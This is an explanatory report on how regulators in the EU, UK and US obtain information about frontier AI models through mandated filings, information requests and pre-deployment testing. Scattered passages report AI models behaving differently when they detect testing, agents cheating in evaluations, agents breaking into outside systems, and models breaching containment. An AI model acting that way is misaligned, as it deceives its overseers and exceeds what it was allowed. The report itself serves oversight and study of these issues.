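# Compelled disclosure and hands-on testing: how regulators learn about frontier AI models

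## What regulators need to know and the bodies that try to find out

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran its own experiments on Claude Mythos Preview. The US company Anthropic had kept the model from general release because it was good at finding security flaws. The European Union had a stronger law than the UK, but neither its AI Office nor its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed any access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

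Governments have two ways of learning about the most capable AI models. In compelled disclosure, the law requires a developer to give a public authority documents, answers to questions and accident reports, or face a penalty. In hands-on testing, a public body runs experiments on the model itself, which is called pre-deployment testing when it happens before release. The EU built its system around disclosure, while Britain and the United States built theirs around testing that developers agree to.

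European law was of little use in April for two reasons. First, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gave the European Commission enforcement powers over the makers of these models only from 2 August 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* records that a Commission spokesperson promised to secure access to Mythos after that date if necessary. Second, according to Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the Act, Anthropic had not put the model on the market, so the Act's binding duties had not begun. But The Decoder notes that, under the EU's guidelines, a model used only internally may still count as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

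### Frontier models and the EU's legal class

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. The definition is tied to a point in time because capabilities advance quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

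"Most capable" is too vague for EU law, so the AI Act defines a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways a model can qualify. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The second is by designation: the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when technology makes them out of date.

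Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the figure early and can report it before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold of 10^25 operations may pose systemic risks, for instance because of how many people they reach or what software others build around them. A model can also pass the threshold and still be well behind the frontier. The legal class therefore overlaps heavily, but not completely, with the frontier. The Commission says a handful of companies make all the models in the class.

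Those companies know far more about their models than any government does because they chose the training data, ran the training, tested successive versions and hold the records of how staff and customers have used the models. They also decide who else gets access. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations that it did not name. An outside government normally starts with the same access as any paying customer, and with less before release. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, was in talks with Anthropic that April and learned something useful about how the model worked, but it could not test the model itself.

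### Five kinds of question

To judge a frontier model, a regulator needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how it tends to behave unsupervised, how the developer trained it and uses it internally, and what has already gone wrong. Regulators can best learn about capabilities and safeguards from experiments, and about training, internal use and past accidents from documents, but questions about behaviour don't fit neatly into either group.

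Even capability, which sounds like the easiest thing to settle, is hard to measure fully. AISI's main exercise for Mythos Preview was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, so a tester who allowed more tokens would probably have seen better results. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get through a well-defended one. A test like this gives something closer to a minimum for the model's abilities under the test conditions than a full measure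 of them.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A tester ideally wants the model both with and without them, to learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat and what an attacker would gain by defeating them. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers give the US testing centre versions with reduced safeguards. A written filing can describe the safeguards in detail, but its reader depends on how hard the developer tried to break them.

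Unsupervised behaviour concerns what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model may be able to delete a log file or work around a restriction but never do it, or do it only once in a thousand long unsupervised tasks. Testers can set up such tasks and watch, but a model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently for that reason, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Models can also distort results more simply by cheating, and the US centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The developer's records of real use are in some respects better evidence because they show how the model behaves outside a test, but a government has to ask for them.

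Regulators need documents to learn how much computation went into a model, what data the developer used, and whether the company's own engineers have been relying on it for months, because no experiment on the finished model will reveal these things. Under the AI Act, a provider that learns its model will fall into the systemic-risk class has to tell the Commission, often while training is still under way and before any tester would normally hear of the model.

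Testing also cannot reveal past accidents. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, which are events that cause grave harm. The United States has relied on requests. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the result.

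### The four bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, though people often wrongly call it an agency. The Commission set it up through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, placed it inside the department that handles communication networks and technology, and told it to follow that department's management plan. The same decision gave the office the job of developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models.

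Most of the providers concerned have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from them and discussed their methods in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists demands for information, requests for access to a model, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and withdrawal or recall of the model. The Commission still calls dialogue its first choice and keeps these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

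The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its present name in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as a research organisation. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, fine one that refuses, or stop a release. Instead, it offers developers expertise and a channel into government.

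The American counterpart started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities, as the US non-profit SSTI reported. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre is still the same small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and CAISI is still the more convenient name.

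According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an unusual job for a testing laboratory, and it complicates the centre's standing, meaning the weight that other governments and developers give to its views in talks on AI risk. An EU official has some reason to wonder whether a finding from the centre reflects its testing or its job of representing American interests.

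CAISI also shares this work with the intelligence services. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", an American category for which the order sets no threshold. The order's testing provisions explicitly do not authorize compulsory licensing.

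ENISA is the oldest of the four. The EU founded it in 2004 as an agency for network and information security and made its mandate permanent in 2019. It is legally separate from the AI Office and cannot enforce the AI Act against model providers. In September 2026, the Commission named ENISA as the body testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This was the EU's best-known hands-on work that year, although ENISA cannot demand a model on its own authority.

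| Body | Legal status | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Demand information, seek access to models, prepare fines and orders | Act as an authority separate from the Commission |
| AISI | Directorate of a UK government department | Test models that developers share, publish findings, advise ministers | Demand access, fine a company, block a release |
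| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Centre within NIST, US Commerce Department | Sign voluntary agreements, lead unclassified evaluations, assess foreign models | Demand access, fine a company, block a release |
| ENISA | EU agency | Advise on cybersecurity, test models that developers share | Enforce the AI Act against model providers |

The comparison between the two routes is uneven because AISI and CAISI are not regulators, while the EU's route includes a power to test. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. On paper, the EU can do everything the British and American bodies do and can also punish a refusal. But a regulator learns nothing from a legal right to test until someone competent uses it, and Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, doubted that the AI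 Office had the resources its mandate required.

### Six measures for the comparison

The routes can be compared on six measures at each stage of a regulator's work. Coverage, timing, depth and verifiability mostly determine how much a government knows. Durability and freedom to share have more to do with whether others can rely on that knowledge.

- Coverage of developers is the share of the companies that matter which a route reaches. By May 2026 five developers had testing agreements with CAISI, the newest being Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced, whereas the AI Act also binds companies such as Meta that had declined to sign the Code of Practice. Models that anyone can download reverse the advantage. AISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act's requirement of a legal representative in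 the EU meant little in DeepSeek's case.

- Timing is how early the knowledge arrives. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement; seven weeks after that announcement, Commission officials were still preparing to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

- Depth of access is how much of a model a tester can reach, from ordinary queries to its internal workings. CAISI's versions with reduced safeguards are deeper access than a customer gets, and the BSI's conversations with Anthropic were shallower.

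- Verifiability is whether anybody can check a finding without taking the developer's word for it. CEPS wants the AI Office to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house for exactly this reason. Government testing can fall short here too: under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the classified standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects.

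- Durability is whether access survives a change of mind by a company or a government. In June 2026 Washington cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's most powerful models, as Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported. Institutions can shift as well as access, and in October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

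- Freedom to share findings is how far a body may tell allies, other regulators or the public what it has learned. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. CAISI had by then stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, although it has not gone silent altogether: in late November it asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

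## Reading the documents developers must file

The European Commission can learn that a frontier model exists before its developer has finished training it, but most of the detail comes later. Under the AI Act and the Code of Practice, documents are due at different times, from the training run to well after release. Developers keep some of the most informative ones on file until the AI Office asks for them.

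### The duties in the AI Act

The first document a provider must file is a notification to the European Commission. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, it is due "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once the provider's model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model above the compute threshold. The two weeks also start if the provider learns that the model will have those capabilities. Recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this on the grounds that developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

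A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

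AISI and CAISI have no right to such early notice. But regulators learn little from a notification beyond the model's existence and scale, and they will learn less as large training runs become common. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

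Next comes technical documentation, which every provider of a general-purpose model must write, apart from those that release smaller models under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording: the documentation covers the model "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The minimum contents, listed on Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, include:

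- the architecture and number of parameters (the numerical values that training sets);
- the main design choices, with the developer's reasons and assumptions;
- where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and filtered it, and how many data points there were;
- the computation used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

Providers of systemic-risk models must add a detailed description of how they evaluated the model, with the results, and of any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This file would be useful to a regulator, but the provider only has to hand it over "upon request". The only document under Article 53 that the public can read is a summary of the training data.

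The heaviest duties apply only to systemic-risk models. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the provider must evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. The article does not define "adequate". It requires the provider to send regulators incident reports, but not its risk assessment or any other document.

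These duties do not yet apply to every model on sale. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The newest models, which regulators worry about most, get no extra time.

### The framework and the Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the obligations in Article 55 into documents with deadlines. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission, requires two main documents. A safety and security framework sets out how the company manages risk across all its models, and a Model Report applies the framework to a single model.

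In the framework, the developer defines risk tiers for each danger in terms of measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and names who is responsible for what. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the four dangers that every signatory must include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

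The Model Report is longer and more specific. The developer describes the architecture, the training method and data, and how it has used the model so far, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The developer also supplies all relevant evaluation results, explains how it scored them, and compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of a model pushed to its full abilities. Finally, it describes its security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

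For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples are especially useful to a sceptical reader because they can help show why a model got its score. A low score on a hacking test, for example, could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it gave up early because a tool had crashed.

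Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission of a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June. It must have approved its framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notification, and must give the AI Office access within five business days of approval. The framework must also be approved at least two weeks before release, so a developer that releases a model soon after notification has less time. The Model Report is due by 1 June. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, around 22 June. The developer must meanwhile supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the risk landscape.

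So the AI Office may first see the detailed test results on the day the public gets the model, or three weeks after. The Code does not require the developer to wait for a reply to its Model Report before release. A government would most want to object in the last weeks before a launch, and during that time a pre-deployment tester is better placed than someone who reads filings. The AI Office is better informed after the launch, because signatories must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

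The AI Office receives the framework unredacted. It also receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires the developer to redact it. That exception may grow, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government is setting up classified testing. A company could learn a classified result about its own model that it is not allowed to share with the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lets developers remove anything from the summary that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

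### One system card, marked against the Code

Frontier developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The FAR.AI talk calls Model Reports "basically system cards", but although the two cover the same subjects, system cards fall short of Model Reports. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches each measure in a late draft of the Code to passages in the leading companies' public documents, and the same method works for a single card.

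OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it is candid in places. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) highlights two of its passages. One concerns tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in such a test doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, OpenAI's rule gives a score of 70%, while counting refusals as failures gives 40%. OpenAI's rule is cautious because it risks overstating a danger rather than missing it, but anyone who compares two companies' scores without knowing their rules could be misled.

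In the other passage, OpenAI reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its trained tendency to act as intended) as the safeguard, and stated that it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning.

| Model Report item | What the public can read | What the AI Office is entitled to see |
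|---|---|---|
| Scoring of evaluations | GPT-6 Astra card: refusals count as successes | All relevant results and scoring methods, with random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Legibility of the model's reasoning | GPT-6 Astra card: monitoring became harder and less reliable | Whatever it needs to judge how this changes the risks |
| Reasons for release | GPT-6 Astra card: alignment is the main safeguard | A detailed justification, the safety margins, the conditions that would undo it, and how the company decided |
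| Security against theft | The Code requires only a high-level description | The attackers the company has in mind, every protective measure, and any departure from the Code's list |
| Use inside the company | The Code has no specific publication duty | How the company has used the model, including on other models |
| Plans for the next six months | The Code has no specific publication duty | Intended techniques, expected changes in capability, new safeguards |

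The right-hand column lists what the AI Office is entitled to see, though developers may choose to publish some of it. A good system card describes much of what the first three rows cover, on evaluations and safeguards, so there the AI Office mainly gains the raw material to check the developer's account. On security, internal use and future plans, which the last three rows cover, the AI Office is much better informed than anyone else outside the company.

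### Developers that have not signed

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Articles 52, 53 and 55, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It does not have to file a Model Report, because only the Code requires one. From Meta, for example, the AI Office can count on a notification, a public data summary and incident reports, but it has to request nearly everything else.

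The Commission has tried to discourage this. According to Christoph, it promises signatories increased trust in its guidelines and warns other companies to expect more requests for information and to have to answer in more detail. Companies can also sign some chapters and not others. When the European Commission (2025) listed the first signatories, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

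The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) exists. Only such a standard gives providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this presumption as the benefit of signing the Code. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can read a signatory's complete set of filings and still find a breach.

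### California and New York

American states compel disclosure as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details.

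SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. On this subject, the state agency may hear from developers more often than the EU's AI Office does.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

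The two state laws rely mainly on publication, so journalists, researchers and rival companies do much of the reading. The EU's system gives the fullest account to one expert reader in confidence. Neither state receives anything as detailed as an unredacted Model Report with samples of the model's output. The penalties also differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Christoph calculates that the EU's maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

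The documents developers must file in different jurisdictions overlap a good deal. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and existing company policies. Oddly, US states can demand documents from frontier developers, but CAISI cannot.

### What filings show that tests cannot

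Training compute is the clearest example of something regulators can learn better from a developer's filings than from testing the model. Performance is a poor guide to how much compute was used, because training methods keep improving, but the developer knows the figure.

Internal use probably matters more, because a company may use an unreleased model to train or check its successor. A subtle flaw in the unreleased model could then affect later models whose own test results look fine. A Model Report must describe such use, which a tester with access only to the successor would have no reason to suspect.

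Filings can also reveal that a test was never run. An outside tester may know only about its own experiments, but a Model Report must contain all the relevant results, so an experienced reader can notice a gap and ask about it. A developer that used no independent evaluator must also justify that. The Code requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least once a year and list every instance in which they failed to follow them. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the framework and its updates, but the office may have to ask for the assessment, which is likely to reveal more.

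Someone who steals a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) can strip out its safeguards and run it wherever they like. Regulators can't learn how well a company guards that file by querying the model. A signatory must tell the AI Office which attackers it intends to keep out, including its own staff, and how each protective measure contributes, though a document can't establish whether the measures work.

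### Selective, vague and late filings

Martino Lena argues that the Code names the stages at which developers owe disclosure but leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore comply while revealing little. It can also present a judgement as if it were a technical method, as with the scoring of refusals. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements, and that each developer be required to state what it decided at each point and on what principle. This would make filings easier to compare across companies, but it would do less about a developer that answers every question vaguely.

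Vagueness is a problem in the filings that outsiders can read. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public training-data summary should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's template for the summary is fairly specific. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, developers must list the public datasets they used and the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of data collected.

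The best assessment of developers' public summaries comes from AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The group found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By the group's preliminary count, another 20 models lacked a required summary.

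The summaries are worse in their details than their grades suggest. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most reported using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version, so readers can't tell which pages the developers used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter illegal content, which doesn't make clear whether it did. Google covered whole families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries that often showed important differences between related models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

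Many of the summaries were also late. The duty to publish has applied to new models since August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies that had signed the Code and then released new models without a meaningful summary. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, online by April 2026, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. By 7 August all three had published at least one. The approach of fines seems to have prompted them to publish when the legal duty alone had not, although the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

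Model Reports are not necessarily as thin as the public summaries of training data. Developers have a motive to keep those summaries vague, because a public list of scraped websites would help anyone who wants to sue over copyright. That motive mostly disappears when the reader is a regulator bound by confidentiality. The public summary is also narrow by design. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that European and Californian rules on data summaries leave the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems hidden. California's rule is in a separate law, AB 2013, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also examines. In the EU, Orr's objection applies to what the public sees, but the AI Office can demand the technical documentation, which must include the developer's methods for selecting data and the reasons for its main design choices.

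The summaries do show how some of the same companies behave when a filing duty does not yet carry a penalty. After two incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

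## Demanding answers that were not volunteered

When a developer's filings leave gaps, the European Commission can demand the missing facts through a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. AISI and CAISI can ask a developer the same questions, but the developer can refuse to answer. The Commission first used the power on 24 August 2026, and in early December it was still reading the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

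### From conversation to fine

The AI Office normally starts with informal compliance dialogues, which the European Commission expected to continue, and if anything intensify, once it could enforce the Act. If these don't settle a matter, *Article 91* lets the office open a "structured dialogue" before it sends a formal request. The article doesn't define the term. The office could use this dialogue to find out what records a company keeps, since a formal request has to specify what the Commission wants.

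The request must also state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The law sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one each time. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to write, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. A provider therefore can't refuse to answer a question because nobody at the company has written the answer down.

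The Commission can only ask questions that bear on compliance. This limit is loose for the maker of a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 covers risk assessment, security and incidents. The maker of a smaller model has few obligations beyond technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, so the Commission can ask it about much less.

Outside scientists can also prompt a request for information. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) introduced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, with backgrounds that include frontier AI and technical auditing. If the panel needs information for its work and gives good reasons, the Commission may choose to request it on the panel's behalf.

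The company's authorised representatives must supply the answer. Lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, it must take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice, which could help signatories.

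The same ceiling applies whether a company breaks the Act's main duties, ignores a request or gives a false answer. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to comply with a request, but Article 101 contains no such figure. These amounts probably come from Article 99, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its *CHAPTER XII* page. That article applies them to false information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some AI products. If the ceiling for ignoring a request were 1%, a developer with a serious breach to hide would have a reason to stay silent and risk the smaller fine.

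A fine would still take a while. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex sets out the procedural safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, these include access to the case file and limitation periods, and the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

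### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested.

In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer, and only a formal decision obliges it to reply. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, failure to comply with any Article 91 request is a ground for a fine. But the two-stage escalation that Euractiv describes looks a lot like the older practice, and a company that ignored its first letter would probably get a second one before it was fined.

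A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv gives that number for the questions about copyright, and reports separately that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler describes requests to general-purpose providers, with additional questions under Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. These accounts are consistent if the Commission sent a broad set of questions to every company on its list and a longer set to a few.

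Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv two days after the requests went out. They covered three subjects:

- security, meaning how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model;
- outside evaluation, meaning how much access developers give to external testers and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
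- monitoring, meaning how developers watch the use of a model once the public has it.

A tester who only queries a finished model can learn little about any of these. The questions about outside evaluation also let the AI Office learn about hands-on testing it did not take part in. If a developer gave one institute a week with a restricted version of a model and another institute a month with a fuller one, its answer should reveal the difference.

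The formal requests about copyright were more narrowly targeted. Virkkunen said they went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission did not send requests to every provider because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. This is sensible for a small office, and it gives developers a reason to talk openly. But the companies that did not receive a formal request may have faced a weaker legal threat when they explained themselves. Article 101 lists false information together with failure to answer an Article 91 request, so it is unclear whether it would cover a misleading remark in an informal meeting.

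Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the Commission is keeping its promise to treat signatories of the Code of Practice with more trust. Christoph had suggested before the powers took effect that visibly heavier questioning of non-signatories such as Meta would give them a reason to sign, but this can't work if other companies can't see the difference in treatment.

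### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins followed in October. In a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In another speech that day, she called existing European rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*).

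In Dublin on 14 October she said publicly that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she named no company. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named both firms that day and described the EU as investigating them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during a company's own research.

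The European Commission later revealed that it had required OpenAI and Anthropic to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions after the meeting of 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

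The demand for every instance is especially useful because it could reveal breaches the AI Office had never heard of. The office already knew about the break-ins that had made the news, and asking only about those would have produced only a fuller account of them. Asking for all of them also made omission risky, since an incomplete answer is a ground for a fine.

Very little about the replies is public. Both companies have answered, and a spokesperson for the Commission said it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The spokesperson stressed that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, so the "investigation" in the October headlines was not yet a formal one. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. If they do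 open, the replies may have raised new concerns or failed to remove the old ones. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether the companies disclosed any further breaches.

### Who has to answer, and how soon

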